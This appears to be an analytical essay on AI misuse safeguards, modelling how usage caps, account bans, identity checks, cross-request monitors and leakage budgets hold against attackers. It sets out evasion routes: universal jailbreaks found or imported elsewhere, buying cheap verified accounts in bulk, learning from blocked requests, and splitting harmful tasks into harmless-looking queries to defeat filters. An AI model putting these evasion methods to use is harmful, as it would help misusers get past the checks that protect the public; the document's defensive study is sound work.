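The probability of one exact sentence is a poor measure of harm, since a model can give the same instructions in many different words. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each query and counted those containing a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether any query would elicit such an answer more than half the time.

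The forecasts apply only to non-adaptive adversaries. A model wrote the queries in advance, without seeing which ones failed, and the method assumes that queries after release will come from the same distribution as the test queries. People who adjust their requests to a model's responses break that assumption. The experiments also measured the models' own refusals, without a separate output filter. A provider could apply the method to a filtered system by counting only the harmful answers that reach the user, but the accuracy figures might not hold for that system.

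### Later tests of the forecast

Later research found conditions under which the forecast fails. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each prompt by the probability that the model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. An offensive first word is far less serious than instructions for a weapon, but these prompts came from real users, whereas a language model wrote the prompts for the 2025 tests.

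Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast's error into parts. Random variation in the highest test scores usually makes the forecast slightly too high. The true tail may also curve away from the straight line, making the forecast too high or too low. The most worrying part arises when users send a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts, so the forecast can be far too low.

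They propose training the model so that its highest risk scores follow the line more closely. In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. It also lowered the worst-case risk, so the gain in predictability did not come from making the models more dangerous.

Angell and colleagues estimated how likely a model was to give any harmful answer, rather than the probability of a single sentence. They altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered version, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly. Estimates for 30% of 7,725 requests accurately predicted the worst-case risk in the other 70%. However,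 the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first, compared with a hundred times in the test from 900 to 90,000. The technique also requires access to the model's internals, which a provider has but an outside tester usually lacks.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only prompts and responses. The method searches in stages, keeping the most severe results at each stage and generating similar prompts from them. If three stages each keep a tenth of the results, the final group represents about one prompt in a thousand. Eshra and colleagues tested the method on overlong and repetitive answers, not on misuse. They caution that its probabilities refer to an artificial set of prompts and do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in real use.

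### A jailbreak that everyone can use

The calculations so far treat each person's success as independent. But with a universal jailbreak, one person's discovery can raise everyone else's chance of success to nearly 100%.

Suppose that each harmful attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a universal jailbreak, that once someone finds one, everyone uses it on every later attempt, and that the safeguards otherwise hold. The chance that somebody finds one within a month is about 86% with 20,000 attempts a month and about 2% with 200.

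The cap leaves fewer attempts to discover the jailbreak and fewer later attempts to use it. Allowing for when the discovery happens, the open service would produce about 11,400 harmful outputs a month on average, and the capped service about 2. A hundredfold cut in attempts therefore reduces the expected harm about 5,700-fold. As long as discovery remains unlikely, the expected number of harmful outputs is roughly proportional to the square of the number of attempts, so a hundredfold cut can reduce harm by a factor of up to 10,000.

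One in 10,000 may be too high an estimate for a well-defended system. In the tests by Cunningham and colleagues described earlier, skilled people found four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 queries, or about one per 174,000. At that rate, the same cap would reduce expected harm about 9,600-fold, because even on the open service the chance of a discovery each month would be only 11%.

This is the strongest argument so far that a usage cap might allow a weaker filter, but it assumes that every attempt is equally likely to uncover a jailbreak. A cap that excludes 99% of casual misusers but admits the one expert likely to find a jailbreak would barely change the chance that one is found, though fewer people would be able to use it.

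A larger problem is that people can find jailbreaks elsewhere. The cap does not prevent someone from discovering a jailbreak on another company's service, or on an older model open to everybody, that also works on the capped service. The table shows how quickly the extra benefit disappears if there is some chance that users get a working jailbreak from elsewhere at the start of the month.

| Illustrative chance that a jailbreak arrives from outside | Harmful outputs, open service | Harmful outputs, capped service | Reduction due to the cap |
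|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11,400 | 2 | 5,700-fold |
| 10% | 12,200 | 22 | 560-fold |
| 50% | 15,700 | 101 | 155-fold |
| 100% | 20,000 | 200 | 100-fold |

Even a 10% chance that the jailbreak arrives makes the expected harm on the capped service about 11 times as large. If the jailbreak is certain to arrive, the cap reduces harm only in proportion to how much it reduces the number of attempts, as in the basic formula.

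People who find a jailbreak may also choose not to use it immediately. A blog post, *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, argues that they may save it for a more capable model. Using a jailbreak makes it easier for the provider to discover and fix, while waiting risks the possibility that someone else reports it or that it doesn't work on later models. The post assumes that the chance of a jailbreak still working halves every *h* months, and that its value grows by the same fixed amount each time model capabilities double, which happens every *τ* months. The expected value of waiting *t* months is then:

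**2^(−*t*/*h*) × (1 + *t*/*τ*)**

This is highest when *t* = *h*/ln 2 − *τ*, or at *t* = 0 if that is negative. With the post's doubling time of 4.3 months, someone whose jailbreak had a half-life of a year would do best to wait about 13 months. If the half-life were less than three months, they would do best to use it immediately.

The post has no data on what attackers do, and nobody knows how long an unpublished jailbreak typically keeps working. Its argument still makes several months without observed successful misuse weaker evidence that a rate-limited service has good safeguards. The safeguards may be good, or someone may already have a jailbreak from an earlier model and be waiting for a reason to use it.

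### The comparison with a bank PIN

A cap on attempts can make a weak barrier acceptable, which is why bank cards don't need longer PINs. A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values, and a thief who could test one every second would get through them all in under three hours. If the bank blocks the card after three wrong guesses, the thief has only a 0.03% chance of guessing a randomly chosen PIN.

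The limit on PIN guesses works partly because it applies to the card, so a thief cannot get three more guesses by using another machine. A person who reaches a rate limit on an AI service may be able to open another account. Each card also has its own PIN, so a correct guess opens only one bank account, while a universal jailbreak is more like a PIN that opens every bank account.

Banks can also recognise every wrong guess, and owners seldom make three in a row. An AI provider that closed accounts after three blocked requests would shut out many legitimate users, because most blocked requests are legitimate.

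The most important difference is that a person can learn more from a failed request than from a wrong PIN. A wrong PIN rules out only one number in 10,000. A blocked request can show which subject or wording triggered the filter, and an answer that stops partway through can show how far the person got. The next attempt may then have a better chance than the last.

Suppose a person's first attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and they learn enough from each failure to make the next attempt 10% more likely to succeed (both figures are invented). After 10 tries, the chance of at least one success is 1.6%, compared with 1.0% for someone who learns nothing. After 50 tries, it is about 70%, compared with 4.9%. A provider that assessed the safety of a 50-request cap using the miss rate on first attempts would underestimate the chance of success by a factor of 14.

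An attacker learns from earlier tries, which makes the later ones the most valuable, so a cap strict enough to prevent those would be very effective. In this example, though, the cap would have to be about 10 requests in total, which is too few for ordinary use.

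## Accounts, people and bans

A provider enforces its rate limit on each account separately, so a person's real limit depends on how many accounts they hold:

**requests per person = accounts × limit per account**

In the earlier example, a person who needed 693 tries for an even chance of success took about ten weeks at a limit of 10 requests a day. With ten accounts, the same number of tries takes about a week, and with 70 accounts, about a day. The delay therefore depends on how much extra accounts cost.

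### The price of another account

Many online services text a code to each new user's phone to confirm that a real person is signing up. Vendors sell these verifications in bulk. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025), the first systematic study of this market, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index. The index tracks the daily price of a verification in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms.

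The price of verifying an account differs greatly between countries. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) reports that a verification cost an average of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia over the year to July 2025, but $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan. "The costs are absolutely trivial," Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, said in The Jerusalem Post. Verifying 69 extra accounts would cost about $18 at the American price and $340 at the Japanese price.

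Some purchases fail. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% with another. If a buyer paid the average American price for every attempt, each working account would cost about $1.24 at the lower success rate and $0.29 at the higher one.

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo identification. Strict rules in one country don't protect a service that accepts users from everywhere, because an attacker can buy accounts from whichever country is cheapest. WhatsApp and Telegram are partial exceptions because they display a user's phone number, so an influence campaign needs local numbers. Before national elections, the price of an account rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram. The researchers found no link between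 elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram, where an account from one country can address voters in another. A chatbot is more like Facebook, because its answers are just as useful whichever country the account comes from.

The election figures also suggest that prices rise with demand. Accounts on a service with a waiting list might therefore cost much more than those on an open one, which would make a cap on the number of accounts harder to get around.

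These prices cover only phone verification, and the Cambridge announcement gives none for an AI service. If a provider also required a subscription at, say, $20 a month, the 69 extra accounts would cost another $1,380 a month, far more than the phone verifications.

### Fraudulent accounts by the thousand

Anthropic's 2026 disclosures give an idea of how many accounts a well-funded organisation can obtain. They concern distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from distilling Claude, and the company does not sell access in China.

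In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June, it made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter to American officials (Eastland, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*, 2026). The Alibaba campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June, according to Avcioglu (*Anthropic accuses Alibaba of illicitly accessing Claude AI model*, 2026). In September, Anthropic added more cases in a longer report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

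The table gives Anthropic's approximate figures, with averages calculated from them.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, disclosed in February | 16 million | 24,000 | 670 | period not given |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 1,150 | 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | 3 million | 3,500 | 860 | 860 |
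| Moonshot, ten days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 | 6 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 1,500 | 270 | 13 |

Apart from Alibaba's busiest day, the daily averages are modest. They probably understate how heavily each account was used while open, because Anthropic closed some accounts partway through. Even so, a limit of 100 requests a day would not have affected an account that sent 26 a day.

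On the busiest day, a limit of 100 would have forced Alibaba's operators to use about 30,000 accounts instead of 3,500. Needing that many accounts would stop most individuals, but phone verification for all of them would cost only about $7,800 at the average American price. Anthropic had already found a single network running more than 20,000 accounts at once. Commercial services that resell access to Claude run such networks and can spread the cost over many customers.

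Bans did not end the campaigns either. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

This is all one company's account of its competitors' behaviour. Anthropic says it is highly confident in its attributions, and Alibaba had no comment on the June letter. After American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of similar copying, the Chinese foreign ministry called the accusations groundless, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026).

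Copying a model also differs from the other kinds of misuse discussed so far because most of the requests are harmless individually and become valuable only in very large numbers. Someone who wants help with a poison may need only a few answers and a few accounts, and has no company budget. The campaigns are therefore weak evidence of what an individual would pay. They do show that limiting each account does not limit the organisation behind it, and that a determined organisation can replace banned accounts by the thousand.

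The September report also describes a case in which the filter was a bigger obstacle than the supply of accounts. The Chinese developer Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity abilities but gave up after Anthropic's cyber safeguards degraded the results. Its staff then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Anthropic had seen no attempts to copy Mythos 5, which the general public cannot use.

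### The race between success and a ban

A ban makes someone use up accounts as well as time. Suppose that each try succeeds with probability *p* and that each failure leads to a ban with probability *d*. Let *S* be the chance that an account achieves a success before it is banned. The first try may succeed, with probability *p*. It may also fail without a ban, with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), in which case the person is back where they started and again has a chance *S*. So

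*S* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*S*

and solving for *S* gives

**chance of success before a ban = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)**

If the filter misses 1% of attempts and one in five failures leads to a ban, each account has about a 4.8% chance of success before it is banned. A person therefore needs about 21 accounts per success on average, and someone with 50 accounts has about a 91% chance of at least one success.

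The average number of tries per success is still 100, with or without bans. Of those 100 tries, 99 fail, and a fifth of the failures cost an account, which makes 19.8 accounts. The successful try needs one more, for a total of 20.8. If an account costs *c*, the average cost of a success is

**cost per success = *c* × (1 + *d*(1 − *p*)/*p*)**

| Illustrative price of an account | No bans | Ban after 1% of failures | Ban after 20% of failures | Ban after every failure |
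|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.26 | $0.26 | $0.52 | $5.41 | $26 |
| $5 | $5 | $10 | $104 | $500 |
| $100 | $100 | $199 | $2,080 | $10,000 |

Whether these costs deter someone depends on what a success is worth to them. If a fraudster expects to make $100 from each harmful output, and a fifth of failures lead to a ban, the fraudster loses money on average when an account costs more than about $4.80. That is roughly the price of a phone verification in Japan and 18 times the price in the United States. Probably none of the costs in the table, except perhaps the largest, would deter someone trying to build a weapon.

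If the filter's miss rate rises from 1% to 5%, the average number of accounts per success falls from 20.8 to 4.8. To keep the cost of a success the same, the provider would have to make accounts more than four times as expensive.

The formula assumes that *p* stays the same from one try to the next, but people can learn from their failures and keep that knowledge after a ban. In the earlier example of a person who learns from each failure, 50 tries gave a 70% chance of success. If a fifth of failures led to a ban, those 50 tries would use up about ten accounts, and American phone verifications for them would cost $2.60.

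Bans based on blocked requests also stop working against anyone who finds a universal jailbreak, because their requests are no longer blocked and so nothing counts against the account. The provider then has to detect the misuse another way, such as by reviewing answers it has already delivered.

### Flags, delays and wrongful bans

If a filter only blocks requests, *d* in the formula is zero, and anyone patient enough to keep trying needs only one account. A filter that also records the block against the account, or "flags" it, gives the provider grounds for a ban. Clifford mentions warnings and temporary reductions in access as steps before a ban. The hypothetical developer described by Clymer and colleagues suspends users who repeatedly make suspicious requests, then warns and bans those who continue, and reports the worst cases to the authorities after a human review.

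Flagging effectively gives harmful requests a lower limit than ordinary ones. In the illustrative case, an account lasts an average of 4.8 harmful attempts, whatever its daily request limit. A user whose requests never trigger the filter keeps the full allowance.

The rate limit is still useful because bans take time. Suppose staff review flags once a day. With a limit of 100 requests a day, a person can make 100 tries before anyone looks, which gives a 63% chance of success at a 1% miss rate. With a limit of 10, the chance is below 10%. The filter identifies the accounts to close, and the limit restricts what those accounts can do in the meantime. A provider that removes its filter because it has a rate limit also loses the flags, and without them the limit loses much of its effect on misuse.

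Filters also flag legitimate users. In the illustrative service used earlier, a million people send about 100 requests each a month, and the filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of legitimate requests. If each block had a 20% chance of leading to a ban, about 95,000 legitimate users would lose their accounts every month, along with nearly all of the 1,000 misusers, so about 99% of the bans would be wrong.

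Banning an account only after five flags in a month works far better. A misuser then has a 4.9% chance of success before the ban, almost unchanged, but only about 160 legitimate users would collect five flags by chance. The filter flags almost every harmful attempt and rarely flags ordinary requests, so five flags distinguish misusers from legitimate users much more reliably than one does.

This calculation assumes that wrongful blocks are spread evenly across legitimate users. In practice they fall mostly on people whose work resembles misuse. If the filter blocks 5% of a toxicologist's requests, she has a 56% chance of getting five flags in a given month. This is one reason to approve some professional users separately.

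Good figures for wrongful bans are hard to find. Anthropic overturned about one in 270 of the bans it made in the first half of 2026, and about one in ten of those that users appealed. Neither figure measures how many bans were wrong. Some wrongly banned people don't appeal, especially if opening a new account is easier, and many of the banned accounts may never have had a legitimate owner.

### Earlier research on detection and the cost of accounts

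Researchers were measuring security by the number of accounts an attacker needs before chatbots became popular. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) studied adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. Finding one can take a long series of queries, each very similar to earlier ones. Any single query may look normal, so they proposed a stateful defence, which records past queries and raises an alarm when new ones resemble them too closely.

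They assumed that opening an account takes some resource, such as a valid credit card or phone number, and that each detection forces the attacker to open another account. The number of detections before the attack succeeds therefore measures the resources the attack requires, as the number of bans does in the formula above. They also noted that a stateful detector cannot detect an attack prepared entirely offline. It also cannot detect a jailbreak that someone has perfected on another model and that works here on the first try.

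*Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) later applied the detector to people who try to make a model do a different task from the one its owner intended. In that version, the detector clears its memory after each alarm, so it can raise at most one alarm in every *k* + 1 queries, where *k* is a number the defender sets. This caps the attacker's costs. With an illustrative *k* of 50, an attack of 10,000 queries would use at most 196 accounts, or about $51 in American phone verifications.

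A stateful detector also has a threshold for how similar two queries must be to count as suspicious. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) proved upper bounds on how many attacks a broad class of these detectors can catch, and analysed how detection trades off against false positives. On a chatbot, a detector that flagged every series of similar requests would also flag students who rephrase the same question until they understand the answer.

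### Linking accounts

Records kept separately for each account miss patterns spread over many accounts, so Anthropic looks for coordination between accounts. A single prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst seems harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts suggest that somebody is collecting training data. Anthropic says that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. Anthropic tries to trace such accounts to an organisation and act against them together instead of banning them one at a time.

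Linking a person's accounts reduces the benefit of buying them in bulk. In the illustrative case, 50 unconnected accounts gave a 91% chance of at least one success. If each ban also had a 10% chance of exposing all the person's other accounts, that overall chance would fall to about 34%. This result comes from applying the ban formula to the whole group, with 4.8% as the chance of success on each account and 10% as the chance that a failed account ends the person's attempts. If half of all bans exposed the group, the overall chance would fall to about 9%.

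These figures hold only if the person cannot start again with a new group of accounts. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's operators had a second pool of accounts ready when the first one closed.

Linking accounts can also harm bystanders. Colleagues may share an office network or a company credit card, so a provider that relies on such connections may ban innocent people. Some of the fraudulent traffic Anthropic found came through credentials stolen from legitimate customers, and closing those accounts hurts the victims of the theft. The network with more than 20,000 accounts mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, so a correct ban on one of its accounts could have cut off several people.

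Linking accounts to people also reduces privacy. Anthropic says it traced some of the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude* (2026) relays one commentator's observation that this amounts to saying the company can easily identify its users. Clifford points out that providers can protect privacy by studying broad patterns of misuse without staff looking at individuals' data. That helps a provider improve its filter, but to keep a particular person from returning, the provider has to know something about that person.

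### Identity checks

If a provider allows one account per passport, a banned user who wants to return needs somebody else's passport. Clymer and colleagues include identity checks among their safeguards for this reason, and say that trying to evade them is likely to arouse suspicion. In their risk model, each ban adds to the time the person has to spend. An identity check might also have exposed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second ChatGPT account.

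An identity check also makes a ban more serious. A banned user with a verified account may be unable to get another, and the provider can give their name to the police, whereas a user with an anonymous account loses only what it cost.

When a provider checks everybody, however, the burden falls mainly on legitimate users. Suppose a service with a million users, 1,000 of them misusers, introduces an identity check that takes five minutes. Its users would spend about 83,000 hours on it. If 2% of them lacked an acceptable document, the check would shut out 20,000 people, or 20 for every misuser. The provider would also hold identity records alongside users' private questions about their health or marriages, and those records could leak.

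Providers can instead check only suspicious accounts. When Anthropic detects signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, it can require users to verify their identity, and it bans those who fail. If the illustrative service required this only of users who reached five flags, it would check about 1,160 people a month instead of a million. A toxicologist who was flagged could keep her account by verifying her identity.

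But checking identity only after five flags does little to raise the price of a new account, because every new account still gets its first few tries unchecked. Anyone who can buy accounts for $0.26 can abandon each one when the provider asks for a passport. Checking suspicious accounts mainly spares legitimate users from wrongful bans. To make accounts more expensive, the provider has to check people when they sign up. It can limit the burden by concentrating on the routes people abuse most, as Anthropic did in February when it tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups.

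### Personhood credentials

A personhood credential is a proposed way to limit each person to one account without collecting names. An issuer, perhaps a government office, checks once that an applicant is a real person who does not already hold a credential. The holder can use cryptography to prove to a website that they have a valid credential without showing who they are. In some designs, each website sees a different but permanent pseudonym for the same person. An AI provider could then recognise a banned user who tried to return, but could not match that user to an account on another website.

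With such a system, the limit per account would become a limit per person, provided that the issuers together gave each person only one credential. If five issuers each gave the same person a credential and the provider accepted them all, that person's limit would be five times the stated one. Holders might also sell or lend their credentials. Another account would then cost whatever the most willing sellers would accept, which could be little if they had no use for the service themselves.

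Requiring a credential would exclude people whom no issuer can verify, as with passports. Wrongful bans would also do more damage. At present, someone whose account a provider closes by mistake can often open another, but a credential that reliably kept out misusers would keep out that person too. At the illustrative rate of 160 wrongful bans a month, nearly 2,000 people a year could regain access only through a successful appeal.

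## Harm that is assembled from many outputs

The calculations so far have counted harmful outputs individually or estimated how likely a person is to obtain even one. Some harmful projects need many pieces of help, which do little damage until somebody has enough of them. A usage limit can be far more effective against these projects, but only if people cannot combine what they get from several accounts.

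### Additive and threshold harm

Harm is additive if every harmful output does its own damage. Each abusive image of a real person hurts that person, so halving the number of images roughly halves the harm. Threshold harm occurs only once a person has gathered enough harmful outputs to complete a task, so half of the instructions for a weapon may do no damage. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) makes a similar distinction between direct harm, where a single message achieves the harmful purpose, and harm from a task that someone splits across many requests.

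Suppose a task needs ten harmful outputs and each try has a 10% chance of getting past the safeguards (both figures are invented). A person then needs 100 tries on average. The chance of finishing within *n* tries is the chance of at least ten successes:

**chance of completion = 1 − Σ C(*n*, *j*) × 0.1ʲ × 0.9ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over *j* from 0 to 9**

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose which *j* of the *n* tries succeed.

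| Illustrative limit on tries | Expected harmful outputs | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 99.6% |
| 100 | 10 | 55% |
| 50 | 5 | 2.5% |
| 25 | 2.5 | 0.008% |

Lowering the limit from 100 tries to 50 halves the additive harm but makes completion about 22 times less likely. Lowering it again to 25 makes completion another 310 times less likely. Lowering the limit has less effect on completion when it starts well above what the task needs. Going from 200 tries to 100 halves the additive harm but reduces the chance of completion by less than half, because nearly everyone finishes with 200 tries.

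Weakening the filter raises the risk just as steeply. If the provider halves the limit to 50 and then lets the miss rate double to 20%, the chance of completion returns to about 56%, which cancels the large reduction in risk from the lower limit.

The same formula applies if the person needs ten particular outputs and keeps trying for each one until it gets through. The formula assumes that the filter fails at random. If the filter reliably blocks one of the ten, retrying will not complete the task unless the person can find that piece somewhere else.

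Few real tasks cause harm only when they are completed. An AI agent working through a task split across requests typically causes smaller harms, such as gaining access to passwords, several requests before the last one. A provider that counted only completed tasks would miss that damage.

### Two accounts that share results

Suppose one person holds two accounts, each with a limit of 50 tries. Together they provide 100 tries, which brings the chance of completing the task back to 55% and cancels the twentyfold reduction. The second account might cost $0.26, the price of an American phone verification.

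If the accounts belonged to two strangers who shared nothing, the chance that at least one of them would finish would be only 4.8%. The provider's records could look the same in both cases. If 1,000 misusers had 50 tries each, about 25 would complete the task working alone, while about 274 of the 500 pairs would complete it if they worked in twos. The expected number of harmful outputs is 5,000 either way, so pooling doesn't change additive harm.

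### Requests that look harmless

In the example, every output was harmful in itself, so the filter had a chance to block each one. Filtering is harder when each request is acceptable and only the combination is dangerous. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, give the harmless analogy of someone building a robot, who might ask separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. These questions seem to have little in common, but the builder can combine the answers.

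Fraudsters have used chatbots to apply for remote jobs under false identities. They asked for help with cover letters and interview questions, as many honest applicants do. A filter that judges one output at a time may never flag such requests. It could have a low miss rate on openly harmful prompts, but that rate would not measure how often people complete the fraudulent task.

A rate limit doesn't help much either. If every request gets through, a task that needs ten outputs takes ten requests. To stop it, the limit would have to be below ten requests for the whole period in which the person is willing to work, which is fewer than the average ChatGPT user sends in three days.

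Testers can also overestimate protection if they count every partial refusal as a block. Liao and colleagues split 600 harmful aims into five neutral-sounding questions each and put them to eight models. GPT-5.2 refused 1.8% of the questions outright and another 19.2% in part, but it still did well in comparisons of how much the combined answers would help someone. Within two model families, the larger versions tended to give more useful answers, so a limit low enough for one model may be too high for its successor.

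### A benchmark for split tasks

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) argues that most public tests of misuse are poorly suited to this problem. Some use tasks that freely available models can already do, so they cannot show what a stronger model adds. Others use questions that even well-guarded models answer. For example, two Claude models answered over 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a widely used set on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

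The researchers built a new set by having a strong model, GPT-4.1, rewrite WMDP questions to make them harder and more harmful. They began with 4,800 candidates and applied three filters:

- several strong models that were willing to answer had to agree on the answer, which left 4,042 questions
- a safety-trained Claude model had to refuse the question, which left 1,227
- weaker, freely available models had to get it wrong in at least four of five runs

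Only 50 biology questions and some cybersecurity questions passed all three filters. The first filter treats agreement among strong models as a sign of correctness, so it would miss an error they all shared.

The benchmark measures how many questions a weak, unguarded model can answer with help from a strong, guarded one. GPT-5 correctly answered 1.3% of the biology questions when given them directly, because it refused nearly all the rest. When the weak model queried GPT-5 about parts of each question and combined the answers, it got about half right. The weak model alone did little better than guessing. The test has only fifty multiple-choice questions, and answering them is very different from carrying out a harmful project. But the result shows that a model's refusal rate on whole questions can greatly overstate the protection its refusals provide. Each question took at most 12 calls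 to GPT-5, which few rate limits would prevent.

Splitting also made the requests harder to detect. The researchers tested Llama Guard, a freely available safety classifier, on fragments of questions that leading models refuse and of WMDP questions that those models answer. They measured its AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen unsafe prompt as more suspicious than a randomly chosen safe one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

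| Prompts to detect | Llama Guard as released | After training on examples of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Fragments of split tasks | 0.60 | 0.76 |

The second column favours the defender because the training examples came from the same attack as the test. A provider would rarely have examples that match an attack so closely.

### Remembering earlier requests

The remaining option is to judge a user's requests together. Brown and colleagues first tried a rolling window, in which a classifier reads a user's most recent requests, up to about 100. This worked when about half the requests were harmful, but failed when a user sent many ordinary requests in between, which pushed the suspicious ones out of the window.

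Their second design scores every request as it arrives and keeps the 30 most suspicious from the user's whole history, so ordinary requests no longer displace suspicious ones. A language model then reads those 30 together and decides whether they amount to misuse. The AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the smaller Llama Guard, so keeping past requests is of limited use unless the judge can recognize how they fit together.

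The test simulated users who each made between 10 and 400 requests. Large numbers of ordinary requests still raised the false-positive rate considerably for every classifier tested. A provider would also have to store users' most suspicious-looking questions for as long as it wanted to be able to connect them.

*Magnet* (2026) describes a defence that follows the logic of threshold harm more literally. Experts list the capabilities that a harmful project requires. The system marks which of them each session has supplied and adds these to a running inventory for the user. A capability stays in the inventory however much unrelated conversation follows.

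Both defences keep a separate record for each user. *Magnet* assumes that attackers don't spread their activity over several accounts. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker could do so, and suggest that stronger checks on identity or payment would make such records more useful.

### Leakage budgets

An alternative is to limit how much a person can learn in total, without trying to recognise the task. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, developed a mathematical version of this idea. They define leakage by how much a set of answers raises someone's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question. If the confidence is *p*₀ before and *p*₁ afterwards, then

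**leakage = *p*₁ × log(*p*₁ / *p*₀)**

The logarithm measures the relative increase, and multiplying by *p*₁ gives more weight to answers that leave the person nearly certain. Rises from 10% to 90% and from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but the first counts as 100 times as much leakage.

A safeguard meets a budget of ε for *k* requests if the expected leakage over any *k* requests is at most ε, even for the best-chosen questions. Checking every possible combination of questions would be hopeless. Glukhov and colleagues instead prove a bound that builds on single answers. If each answer on its own leaks at most ε, then for questions chosen in advance

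**total leakage over *k* requests ≤ *k* × ε + a term for the dependence between answers**

The extra term covers answers that are informative only in combination. For example, an encrypted message and its key reveal the original text only when someone has both. The term is zero under some conditions, such as when the answers are independent of one another once the secret is fixed. It is large when harmless pieces combine into something dangerous, and a provider that only adds up the leakage of single answers will then underestimate the total.

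When the extra term is zero, the filter's guarantee depends on the usage limit. If each answer can leak up to ε, a provider that enforces a limit of *k* requests can bound a user's total leakage at *k* × ε, but there is no such bound for a user with unlimited requests.

Privacy researchers have studied the same problem. Removing names from a database does not protect the people in it, because a combination of other details may identify them. Differential privacy, the standard mathematical remedy, adds noise to each answer drawn from the data, but privacy loss still accumulates over successive answers.

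Glukhov and colleagues adapt one such method, randomised response. The safeguard returns the model's real answer with probability *t* and an empty answer otherwise. Here *t* is the leakage allowed per answer divided by the most any single answer could leak. Suppose the worst answer leaks 1 unit, the provider will tolerate 2 units per user each month, and the dependence term is zero.

| Illustrative monthly limit | Leakage allowed per answer | Share of requests answered | Average number of real answers at the full limit |
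|---|---|---|---|
| 2 requests | 1 unit | 100% | 2 |
| 10 requests | 0.2 units | 20% | 2 |
| 100 requests | 0.02 units | 2% | 2 |

A tighter limit allows a more permissive filter here. If the provider cuts the limit from 100 requests to 10, it can answer ten times the share of requests. A user who sends every permitted request still receives two real answers on average, so the lower limit reduces wasted requests without letting users learn more.

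Glukhov and colleagues prove that any safeguard meeting the budget, not just randomised response, must restrict honest users whose questions overlap with the dangerous ones. It can freely release only knowledge that does not help answer a forbidden question, so it would restrict a virologist much more than a poet.

The guarantee also has practical weaknesses. It limits only average leakage, so a lucky user may learn more. To calculate it, the provider must already know the most that any single answer could reveal to any plausible attacker. If the budget renews every month, a patient user can keep accumulating information unless the provider counts leakage over the whole life of the account.

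*Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) relates leakage to the number of requests an attack requires. It treats an attack as an attempt to learn something hidden from the model's responses, and gives the minimum as

**minimum number of requests = log(1 / error rate) / information leaked per request**

In an illustrative case, an attacker who gained 0.1 bits per request and wanted an error rate of 1% would need at least 67 requests. Halving the leakage per request would double that number. The study also found that showing users the model's reasoning, or the probabilities behind its words, leaked about half a bit more per request and cut the typical number of requests for a jailbreak from thousands to tens. A limit of several hundred requests might therefore be adequate for a service that hides these details but useless for one that shows them.

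### What collusion does to the guarantee

If several accounts pool their answers, their budgets add up, so ten accounts with 2 units each can together extract 20 units. To keep a group of 20 accounts within 2 units in total, the provider in the example would have to cut the share of requests it answers from 20% to 1% at a limit of 10. This cut would affect every honest user as well.

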